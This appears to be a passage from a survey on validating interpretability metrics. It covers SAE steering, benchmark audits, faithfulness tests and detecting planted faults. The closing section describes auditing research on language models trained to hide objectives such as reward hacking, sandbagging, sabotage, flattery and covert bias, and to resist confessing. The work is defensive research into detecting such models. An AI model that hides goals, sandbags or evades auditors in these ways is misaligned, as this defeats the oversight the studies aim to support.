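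Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, argue that SAEs steer poorly when researchers choose features by what activates them. The paper gives each feature an input score, which measures how well the words that activate it match the words its direction favours, and an output score, which measures how much amplifying it makes the model more likely to produce those words. They found that features with high output scores steered significantly better, while features with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

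To calculate the output score, researchers find a set of words, M, that the feature's direction favours. They then compare the support for M with and without the feature amplified:

output score = P_amplified(M) − P_normal(M), where P(M) = (1 − best rank in M / vocabulary size) × highest probability in M.

Suppose the best word for a cake feature normally ranks 5,000th in a vocabulary of 250,000, with a probability of 0.0001. P is 0.98 × 0.0001, or almost zero. If amplification makes that word the most likely one, with a probability of 0.30, the output score is about 0.30. The score is effectively a one-word trial of steering, so it is much closer to the target measure than a description score.

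Wang and colleagues proposed another selector, Δ Token Confidence. It measures how much amplifying a feature changes the model's confidence in its most likely next word after the neutral opening "From my experience,". In their main experiments, confidence is C = −log p, where p is the probability of the most likely word and lower values mean greater confidence. If amplification raises p from 0.2 to 0.6, C falls from 1.61 to 0.51, a change of −1.10. They keep the features with the most extreme changes in either direction. The score doesn't measure whether a feature promotes the right concept.

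The table shows average steering scores with each selector, and with the 10% of features that had the highest description scores.

| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Top 10% by description score | 0.087 | 0.189 | 0.115 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by Δ Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

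The top two rows are the paper's most relevant result for someone choosing a feature to steer with. Picking the features with the best descriptions lowered steering scores by 35% and 19% on the Gemma models and raised them by only 10% on Qwen. In the comparison of whole SAEs, however, higher description scores went with better steering. The difference may be because the easiest features to describe respond to a single symbol or word, which rarely suits the instruction.

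### How large the improvement from selection is

The abstract reports that Δ Token Confidence improves steering by 52.52% compared with the output score. The averages in the table imply smaller improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%, which average about 30%.

The published figure matches a different calculation, which subtracts the two selectors' improvements over no selection.

| Model | Δ Token Confidence | Output score | Difference |
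|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +146.28% | +74.87% | 71.41 points |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | +132.89% | +70.43% | 62.46 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | +103.73% | +80.03% | 23.70 points |

The differences average 52.52 percentage points, measured relative to the score without selection. On Gemma-2-2B, rising from 174.87% to 246.28% of that score is a gain of 71 points, or a 41% improvement. Wang and colleagues' selector loses to the output score in 3 of the 15 combinations of model and design, although they write that it consistently wins across designs.

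Even the smaller improvements may be overstated. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues formed several subsets of features, some with only one to five features from each extreme. They measured how well each subset steered and, as they describe the procedure, reported the best subset's score from that same measurement. Keeping the best of several noisy results raises the average even if the selector is useless. Suppose again that one feature in ten scores 1.3 and the rest score 0. The better of two randomly chosen features has an expected score of (1 − 0.9²) × 1.3, or about 0.25, almost twice the true average of 0.13. Choosing among more subsets would inflate the result further.

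Wang and colleagues say that they gave both selectors subsets of the same size, but not whether they also kept the best of several subsets for the output score. If they did not, keeping the best subset would have inflated only their own selector's score, which could help explain its advantage of 0.079 (95% interval 0.026 to 0.131) across all 90 SAEs. A fair comparison would choose the subset on one set of instructions and report its score on another.

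Selecting features also changes which concepts the score covers. A user who wants a model to mention cake is not helped if selection drops the cake feature and keeps one for pronouns. A high average score after selection shows that some features steer well, but not that an SAE can steer towards whatever concept a user needs.

### Whether the relationship disappears after selection

In the preprint, Wang and colleagues compared description scores with each SAE's gain from selection, measured as a percentage of its starting score. Tau was −0.069 (95% interval −0.20 to 0.07). They concluded that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the features that steer best.

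But the same improvement is a smaller percentage gain for an SAE that already steers well. Suppose selection raises SAE A from 0.20 to 0.40 and SAE B from 0.10 to 0.30. A is better both before and after selection, but its gain is 100% and B's is 200%. If A also has the higher description score, this pair counts as evidence against the description score, even though the score ranked the two SAEs correctly. SAEs with higher description scores did tend to start higher, so this effect alone can lower the correlation.

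The 2026 version uses the steering score after selection instead of the gain. Tau is 0.082 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.22), so the description score orders about 54% of pairs correctly. The new measure changed the estimate from slightly negative to slightly positive, though neither estimate differs significantly from zero. The abstract still includes the claim that the correlation can become negative, but the most negative group has a tau of −0.19, which could easily arise by chance (p = 0.29).

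The weaker correlation may have a statistical cause. A steering score based on a handful of features is noisier than one based on 100, and picking the best subset adds more noise. The description score is the average over the SAE's 100 random features, most of which the selector discarded. The comparison therefore tests whether an SAE's typical description predicts how well its few best features steer. To learn whether interpretability matters among features that steer well, researchers would have to compare the two scores for each of those features.

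Wang and colleagues plot the scores of individual features in an appendix. Features with high description scores range from useless to very effective at steering, and effective features have description scores at almost every level. The plot supports their broader conclusion that description scores are a poor predictor of steering success, and it doesn't rely on percentage gains or selected subsets.

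### Better labels and other selectors

If poor descriptions are part of the problem, better ones should help. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced automatic descriptions with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched features to tags by checking which features were active in posts with each tag. After discarding features with low output scores and tags with fewer than 50 posts, they kept the 50 best matches.

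For several sites, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though less well than prompting. Much of the benefit remained when Jørgensen and Hansen left out the output score, so their measure of how well a feature matched a tag was useful for finding features that steered well. This is more encouraging for interpretability scores than Wang and colleagues' results, and suggests that automatic descriptions are a large part of the problem.

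However, the new test was easier in some ways. Wu and colleagues tested a sample of features with their existing descriptions, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the pairs of features and tags that matched best. Their tags were also common topics such as baseball, which fit into an answer more easily than a symbol or a grammatical pattern. Prompting also scored higher on these tags, which supports the idea that the test was easier. The LoRA score came from the older concepts, so nobody has yet shown that SAEs match LoRA on the same concepts.

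Jørgensen and Hansen also found that sparsity made little difference to steering. They present this as contradicting Wang and colleagues, but the two findings are compatible. Wang and colleagues found that description scores ranked SAEs more accurately when the SAEs were sparse, which can be true even if sparse SAEs don't steer better.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also questions choosing features by how strongly their activity is associated with a behaviour. It found that using the features with the highest statistical scores gave suboptimal results across several tasks and steering methods. An SAE may split one concept among several features, and features that point in a similar direction to a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well. Selecting only the top-scoring features can miss some of these.

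Steering success also depends on the layer. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) discarded features that barely changed the output, then measured how far the rest must be amplified to have the intended effect. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the remaining features at layer 20 did not have the intended effect even at the highest strength tested, compared with 46% at layer 36. Wang and colleagues trained all their SAEs at one middle layer of each model, so the tau of 0.298 may not hold for SAEs trained nearer the output.

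## Metrics tested where the right answer is known

A third way to validate a metric falls between comparing it with other metrics and testing it against practical use. Researchers build a system whose correct explanation they already know, then check whether the metric scores that explanation above wrong ones. These known-answer tests need no human participants and can show exactly where a metric goes wrong. But a metric that passes may still fail on ordinary models, or measure something with no practical use.

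The most thorough example is *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), an audit of six of the scores in *SAEBench*, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Chanin had helped to develop *SAEBench*.

### Three metrics that use classifiers

Sparse probing tests whether an SAE represents a concept with only a few features. For the concept "this text is in French", researchers pick the k features whose average activity differs most between French and other texts. They train a probe on those features alone and record its accuracy on new texts. A newer version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

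Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) measures whether different concepts depend on different features. Researchers train one probe for each of several professions, find the N features that matter most to the "attorney" probe, and set them to zero. The score is the resulting drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop for the other probes. If the attorney probe's accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.75 and the others' falls by an average of 0.05, the score is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15.

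Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a probe that has learned the wrong thing. Researchers train it to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it relies partly on gender. They then set the N features most associated with gender to zero and test the probe on a balanced set of people:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

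If removal raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.74 and an unbiased probe reaches 0.95, SCR is 0.14/0.35 = 0.40.

SCR and TPP come from SHIFT, a practical method in which a person removes a classifier's bias by switching off features that should be irrelevant to its task. *SAEBench* describes most of its tests as relevant to existing problems but calls sparse probing diagnostic. By that description, SCR and TPP look like better choices than sparse probing for someone who wants to use an SAE.

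### A model with 16,384 known features

Because nobody can list the true features of a language model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, replaced the model with a program that generates artificial activity from 16,384 known features. Each feature i has a direction dᵢ in a space of 768 dimensions. For each example, the program chooses which features are active, gives each a strength cᵢ, and adds them up:

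x = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

Here b is a fixed offset, and about 34 features are active per example on average. The SAE receives only x, but the researchers know every direction and strength.

The program imitates several properties that researchers expect real features to have. There are 21 times as many features as dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. A few features are common and most are rare. Some tend to occur together, and 10,880 features are arranged in 128 trees. In a tree, a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when its parent, "dog", is active, and features with the same parent, such as "dog" and "bird", are never active together.

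Two scores measure how well an SAE has recovered the features:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs SAE directions with true directions so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the similarity of the pairs. Three pairs with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 give 0.70.
- F1 measures whether each SAE feature is active on the same examples as the true feature it matches best.

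Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this a lower-bound test for SAEs. SAE research assumes that a model's activity is a sum of concept directions, and here that assumption holds by construction, so an SAE design that fails is unlikely to work on a language model. The argument is weaker for metrics, because one that fails on artificial features could still work on real ones if their structure differs in a way that affects the metric.

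Some evidence suggests that the artificial model is realistic. Matryoshka SAEs, which put general concepts first by making the early features reconstruct the input on their own, recovered the artificial features best despite poor reconstruction, and they show the same pattern on language models. Another design, Matching Pursuit, reconstructed the activity well by exploiting the overlap between directions, but it did not learn the true features.

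Korznikov and colleagues had found a more extreme gap between reconstruction and recovery in artificial data. When all 3,200 features were equally common, one design explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 features. Another design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features.

### Scoring the same SAE five times

The audit's simplest test doesn't require known features. Chanin scored one published SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B five times on each metric, changing only the random seed, so any spread in the scores is reseed noise. The table reports this noise as the standard deviation divided by the average score.

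| Metric | Average score | Reseed noise | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.852 | 0.3% | 0.012 |
| Description score | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, top 10 | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, top 500 | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, top 10 | 0.025 | 39% | 0.039 |
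| TPP, top 50 | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, top 500 | 0.345 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

The last column gives the smallest difference that is significant at the 5% level when two SAEs are scored once each. This threshold is 3.93 standard deviations, which is √2 (because both scores are noisy) times 2.78 (because five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise).

TPP looks worse in percentage terms partly because its scores are close to zero. In absolute terms, TPP at top 10 is about as noisy as sparse probing with one feature. But its threshold of 0.039 is larger than the average score of 0.025, so a single run could hardly distinguish this SAE from one that scored zero.

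The description score is fairly stable here because it averages over 1,000 features. Wang and colleagues averaged over only 100 in their steering study, so their error from sampling features would be about three times as large.

### Scores during training

Low noise doesn't make a metric valid, since a score that never changed would have no noise. A sound measure of quality should generally rise as an SAE learns, so Chanin next trained four SAEs of two designs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at intervals during training.

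At top 500, both TPP and SCR fell with training. TPP dropped by 0.026 to 0.062 per billion tokens, depending on the SAE, and in most cases the total drop exceeded its reseed noise. At top 10, TPP rose for all four SAEs, but SCR still fell for two of them. Sparse probing and the description score improved with training.

The right answer is less certain here than with artificial features. More training reduces reconstruction error, but the artificial data showed that this doesn't guarantee better features. *SAEBench* warns that its patterns don't hold at 500 features, which is more than a person could reasonably inspect, and reports its main results at 20. The decline in SCR at top 10 is therefore more concerning than the declines at top 500.

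The four SAEs in this group were very different, and the metrics ranked them in broadly similar orders, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.44. For a second group, Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in a single setting. The average correlation between metrics was only 0.08 for this group, and the correlation between sparse probing with one feature and with ten was −0.4.

Machine translation metrics also made far more errors when comparing systems of nearly equal quality. The low agreement could mean that the metrics are poor or that the four SAEs were about equally good. To tell these apart, Chanin trained each version three times with different seeds. Only 7 of 34 scores showed differences between the versions that chance could not easily explain, and four of those seven were reconstruction measures. On several other scores, including SCR at top 10, a different version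 won with each seed. Someone who trained each version once would have picked a winner mostly by luck, and researchers usually compare SAEs that are about this similar.

### Agreement with the true features

For the known-answer test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the artificial data (five designs at seven levels of sparsity) and built artificial versions of the three classifier metrics. A sparse probing task, for example, might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active. Each SAE had room for only 4,096 features, so Chanin assumed it would learn roughly the 4,096 most common ones. The table shows Spearman correlations for tasks built from those features.

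| Metric | Setting | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 feature | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| | 4 features | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| | 16 features | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP | top 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| | top 100 | 0.46 | −0.57 |
| | top 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | top 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| | top 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| | top 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing did best overall. Its correlation with MCC reached 0.87 on tasks that combined two or three features. But it stops distinguishing SAEs once they are fairly good. With 16 features, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on single-feature tasks, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

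TPP was unrelated to MCC at its usual setting of 10. At a setting of 500, the correlation was 0.60. Chanin also ran a control using the 12,288 features that the SAEs had no room for. A measure of what an SAE has learned should show little correlation in this control, but TPP's was 0.71.

At top 10, SCR ranked the trained SAEs about as well as sparse probing did. But when Chanin added a perfect SAE built directly from the true features, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained ones. At larger settings, SCR tended to rank better SAEs lower. Its correlation with MCC was already −0.31 at top 50, a setting within the range that *SAEBench* had found consistent.

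A likely reason is that SCR always removes exactly N features. A perfect SAE needs only one or two features to represent the unwanted concept, so when N is ten, most of the features removed represent other things, and some may carry information that the probe needs. A worse SAE may spread the unwanted concept over many features, in which case removing ten does less harm. SCR's task comes from SHIFT, where a person instead chooses which features to remove and can stop when the irrelevant ones are gone.

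So the two metrics modelled on a practical task tracked true quality less closely than the one meant only for diagnosis. However, quality here meant recovery of the true features, and the audit did not measure success at removing bias from real classifiers. SCR could be a poor measure of what an SAE has learned and still predict how well automatic removal of ten features will work.

The results also depend on whether "true quality" means finding the right directions, which MCC measures, or having features active at the right times, which F1 measures. Researchers have to make this choice even when every feature is known. TPP at top 500 correlates at 0.60 with MCC and −0.49 with F1. Chanin counts a metric as successful if it tracks either, which gives each metric two chances to pass.

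Chanin tested whether the results held for other artificial models by changing how often features were active or how much their strength varied. Across three such models, SCR's correlation with MCC was 0.90, 0.30 and −0.10, which Chanin presents as further evidence against SCR. But each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs, and with so few, three correlations would typically span a range of about 0.85 by chance alone. This makes the evidence much weaker than that from the perfect SAE. Sparse probing's correlations with MCC varied just as much, at 0.90, 0.00 and 1.00. Chanin attributes the zero to an unusual relationship between sparsity and MCC in that group.

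### Deliberately damaged SAEs

Artificial features can't test the description score, which needs real text. But researchers can damage an SAE trained on a language model and check whether its scores fall, because they know which version should be worse. In an appendix, Chanin tested two damaged versions. One had shuffled output directions, so each feature was active on the same text as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The other had random weights, adjusted to keep the same number of features active.

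| Metric | Intact SAE | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Description score | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR, top 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, top 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

RAVEL tests causal editing, such as making a model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

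The shuffling did not affect sparse probing or the description score, because both depend only on when features are active. Steering relies on the output directions, so an SAE could have a high description score but be useless for steering.

SCR and RAVEL clearly detected the damage. The evidence from TPP is weaker because its drop of 0.042 is not much larger than the 0.029 spread between runs on the intact SAE. Chanin recommends avoiding SCR and TPP and reporting sparse probing by default, but someone who reported only sparse probing and the description score would miss this kind of failure.

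All five scores fell for the SAE with random weights, but two were still high enough to mislead. Its description score of 0.694 is close to the 0.71 that a judge can get by answering "none" every time. Without that comparison, 0.694 might look like moderate success.

The partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested were harder to tell apart from trained ones. The description scores differed by only 0.03, but that is nearly twice the audit's threshold of 0.016, so noise is probably not the main problem. The score changes little even when researchers restrict most of what an SAE can learn.

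However, calling the directions "random" overstates that restriction. In the version that came closest to a trained SAE, each output direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A direction can meet this requirement and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a true feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The SAE could therefore learn much about the real features, and its high scores may partly reflect that learning. Versions with fixed random directions are a stricter test.

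*SAEBench* randomised the language model instead. SAEs scored much higher on sparse probing and SCR when the model was trained, but higher on TPP when it was random. *SAEBench* cautions against treating this as a failure of TPP, since probes on a random model start from much lower accuracy, which makes the two TPP scores hard to compare.

### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

A simpler known-answer test changes the explanation instead of the model. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 ways to score a description of a neuron. It begins with six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and an imaginary neuron that is active for pets.

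| Description | Share of activating images that fit the description | Share of fitting images that activate the neuron | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first score is the same for "pet" and "animal", and the second is the same for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Only intersection over union (IoU) gives the correct description the highest score on its own.

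Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two general tests. The missing labels test randomly removes half of the inputs that fit a correct description, to imitate a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds random inputs until twice as many fit, to imitate one that is too broad. A metric passes if its score drops for more than 90% of neurons in each test, both for real neurons and for simulated ones that match a concept perfectly.

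Only five of the 18 metrics passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. Two were borderline and 11 failed. Most failures came from neurons that are rarely active. If a neuron responds to one input in 1,000, a description that fits those inputs and an equal number of others is wrong for half the inputs it fits, but its accuracy over all inputs is still 99.9%.

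A metric's result depends on how inputs are sampled as well as on its formula. Pearson correlation passed the extra labels test when Oikarinen and colleagues drew inputs at random, but failed when half the sample came from the inputs that activated the neuron most. The description score for SAE features also oversamples active passages, so it probably has the same weakness. For example, a feature might be active only in the 1% of passages that mention dogs, but have the description "animals", which fits 3% of passages. The description is then wrong for 2% of passages, so a test with four active and ten random passages would have an expected 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 mistakes, for a score of about 0.99. Yet in ordinary text, two thirds of the passages that fit the description would not activate the feature.

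Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the metrics on neurons with known concepts, such as those in a classifier's last layer that represent its output labels. They scored every pairing of neuron and description and measured how consistently each metric ranked the correct pairs highest, where 1 is perfect. Pearson correlation scored highest, at 0.877, compared with 0.661 for the version that oversampled inputs that activate the neuron.

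Passing the sanity checks only roughly predicted a metric's score. F1 and IoU passed the checks and scored 0.814, while precision failed them and scored 0.804. The checks are useful for ruling out metrics, as Oikarinen and colleagues intended, but can't rank those that remain. Output neurons are also unusually easy to describe, because training gives each of them a single label.

### Editing a model to make one explanation true

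Language models can also explain their own answers in words, and some metrics are meant to measure whether those explanations are faithful. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava used model editing to create cases where they knew which explanations were faithful. They edited "Rihanna is a researcher" into one copy of a model and "Rihanna is a lawyer" into another. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons, so "Rihanna is a researcher" is a faithful explanation for the first copy and an unfaithful one for the second.

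Their measure, causal diagnosticity, is the share of such pairs in which a metric gives the faithful explanation the higher score, so guessing gives 0.5. They tested seven metrics with two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on four tasks. Four of the metrics measure how a model's answer changes when the reasoning written before it is altered, for example by cutting it short, replacing it with dots or rewording it. CC-SHAP compares the input words that mattered to the answer with those that mattered to the explanation.

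| Metric | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the reasoning with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 |
| Rewording | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |
| CC-SHAP on the reasoning | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 |
| Gain in simulation accuracy | 0.013 | 0.077 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

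No metric was reliable across models and tasks. Replacing the reasoning with dots identified the faithful explanation 82% of the time for one model and 28% for the other. Rewording was the most consistent metric. It scored above 0.5 in all eight combinations of model and task, but only five of those scores were significant, and the highest was 0.609.

The scores near zero have a different cause. Simulation accuracy can take only a few values for a single answer, so it usually gives both explanations the same score, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. The baseline of 0.5 therefore applies only to metrics that rarely produce ties. Machine translation researchers had to correct the same fault in how their own procedure handled ties. When Zaman and Srivastava switched the dots metric from a yes-or-no result to a change in probability, its score on facts rose from 0.008 to 0.824 for Qwen.

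The test also fails if the edit doesn't work, so Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other. The models nearly always did for facts, but did so in less than half of cases on a task about capital cities, probably because the edits contradicted well-known facts. Scores on that task are therefore weak evidence about the metrics.

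Even a successful edit may not change how the model reasons. The main experiments put the new fact in the prompt without changing the model's weights. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* reports that the metrics' scores on facts correlated at 0.91 with those from MEMIT, which edits the weights, and concludes that the choice of editing method matters little. But that correlation depends on two metrics that score near zero with both methods, and the published scores for the other six correlate at −0.37. With MEMIT, the dots metric falls from 0.824 to 0.459, so its best result seems to depend on having the fact in the prompt.

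### When experts supply the answers

If researchers can't build the answer into a model, they may use published explanations by human experts as the answer key. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations from six published analyses of circuits, the groups of components that perform a task together, with those of an AI agent that runs its own experiments. The agent appeared competitive with the experts, but some of its apparent mistakes were due to problems with the published answers.

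In one circuit, experts had labelled an attention head a "previous-token head", one that attends to the word or word piece just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may fit the original task better than general text, but an evaluation that treats it as correct would penalise a more accurate description. In another circuit, several heads in a large group did not consistently behave as the experts had described.

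A second problem with published answers is that a language model may have read them. Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, could list the components of one well-known circuit and their roles without running any experiments. During the analysis, it never mentioned recognising the task. When Haklay and colleagues scrambled the experimental results, the agent's performance stayed about the same until the results were more than 70% noise, then fell sharply. The agent therefore used the evidence, but its memory may have helped when the evidence was only partly corrupted.

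Haklay and colleagues propose a score that needs no expert answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good explanation should group interchangeable heads. They validated the score by comparing it with how well the agent's groups matched the experts'. Kendall's tau ranged from 0.03 to 0.74 across five circuits. The lowest value came from the circuit with the disputed head. Because the comparison relies on the same expert answers, it can't show whether the problem is in the new score or in those answers.

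## Interpretability tools and the discovery of planted behaviours

Debugging is hard to use as a target measure because nobody has a full list of the faults in an ordinary model. Researchers therefore plant a fault, give an investigator the tool, and count how often the investigator finds it. The score depends on what the investigator achieves with the tool, whereas in the known-answer tests above, researchers scored a metric or explanation directly.

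### Heatmaps and planted shortcuts

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to tell birds from dogs using pictures in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The classifier learned to use the background, since it could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when the pictures contained no animals. A faithful heatmap should therefore mark the background.

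Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from 15 methods with two versions of the right answer, using a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1 and random ones about 0. One version marks the whole background, and the other adjusts this using the method's own heatmap of an empty background. Every method scored at least 0.78 on the adjusted version, which they took as evidence that heatmaps identify the shortcut. But VarGrad scored highest on the adjusted version (0.98) and second lowest on the plain one (0.08). Because the adjusted version is partly built from the tested method's own output, a method can score well on it by matching that output.

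They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, predicted labels and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier for sale. The table shows the median ratings.

| Heatmap | Sound classifier | Relies on the background | Trained on some wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
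| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Of these three methods, Integrated Gradients matched both versions of the right answer best, but it was the only method where testers rated the sound classifier and the shortcut classifier the same. This is only weak evidence that similarity scores fail to predict debugging success, because the comparison covers just three methods and the similarity scores came from the bird and dog classifier. Testers firmly rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels, but mainly because of its predictions, not the heatmaps.

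Testers often don't know what kind of shortcut to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore warned only some of their 200 participants that the classifier might rely on an irrelevant cue. One group saw no explanations, and another used TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names.

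| Help in addition to predictions | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works when the cue is unknown. The median ratings are slightly more favourable to the methods, because unwarned people with heatmaps or TCAV rated the faulty classifier one point below the sound one, while people without explanations rated the two equally. But they still gave the faulty classifier a 3, the middle of the scale, which would not clearly stop anyone from releasing it.

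Heatmaps also raised false alarms. When the cue was a small text tag on dog photographs, gradient heatmaps had a similarity of 0.76 to a map marking only the tag if the classifier ignored the tag, and 0.71 if it relied on it. On X-rays of hands, Guided Backpropagation marked the tag most clearly when the classifier relied on it, but also when it did not. A test that includes only faulty models would therefore favour a method especially prone to false alarms. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues.

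### Planted triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier to make 12 specific mistakes, each set off by a trigger. For example, it often labelled photographs containing a fork as a cicada. Other triggers were small images pasted into the picture, such as a smiley face, and visual styles applied to the whole picture.

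The first test applied 16 attribution methods to images that contained a pasted trigger. Most did no better, or only slightly better, than an edge detector, which marks outlines and ignores the classifier. The test was also easier than searching for an unknown fault, where the person searching would not know which images to examine.

Casper and colleagues then tested nine methods that search for or generate image features likely to cause a given mistake. For each method, 100 people looked at the results and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and people averaged no more than 50% with any method. None of the methods generally helped people find the style triggers. People who saw the results of all nine methods together did best, though not by a significant margin. The researchers also tried using CLIP, a model that matches images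 with text, as a simulated participant, but it was less accurate and less consistent than people.

Real debugging may be harder than this, because there is no list of eight possible faults to choose from. Casper and colleagues also point out that planting a trigger tends to create an unusually strong association, which may be easier to find than an ordinary fault.

### Auditing games with human teams

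The fault planted in a language model can be a hidden goal or habit. Researchers study how to find these with auditing games, in which investigators try to identify a planted behaviour without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was reward hacking, or getting high scores in training without doing what the trainers wanted. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found it. With so few teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%, so a game of this size can't show which tools help.

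Later games had mixed results. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that deliberately do badly on tests. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access (seeing only a model's inputs and outputs) was not enough to identify them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the AI company Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Random yes-or-no guesses would get all five right one time in 32. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage, so they were probably easier to catch than the models in the other games.

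Games with human investigators are also hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't try again with a different tool. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the humans with AI agents, which can start afresh each time.

### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri and colleagues used such an agent to compare tools across 56 models:

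1. They trained copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half the models learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents that described it.
2. They trained each model not to confess. Half the models learned only from examples of good answers. The rest went through a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions.
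3. An agent running on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had an additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.
4. Another language model checked whether any of the guesses was right.

They repeated this 16 times for each model and configuration, which gives 896 runs per configuration. Five of the tools use the model's internal activity:

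- an SAE, which lists active features with their descriptions
- the logit lens, which translates activity partway through the network into words
- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activity
- honesty steering, which adds the difference between the model's activity on honest and dishonest answers
- a second kind of steering, which uses a direction associated with confessing

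The other seven are black-box tools, which either give the agent more ways to prompt the model or show the agent the results of earlier tests. Three of these have a second language model write many varied prompts, run them all and return the answers.

| Help given to the agent | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
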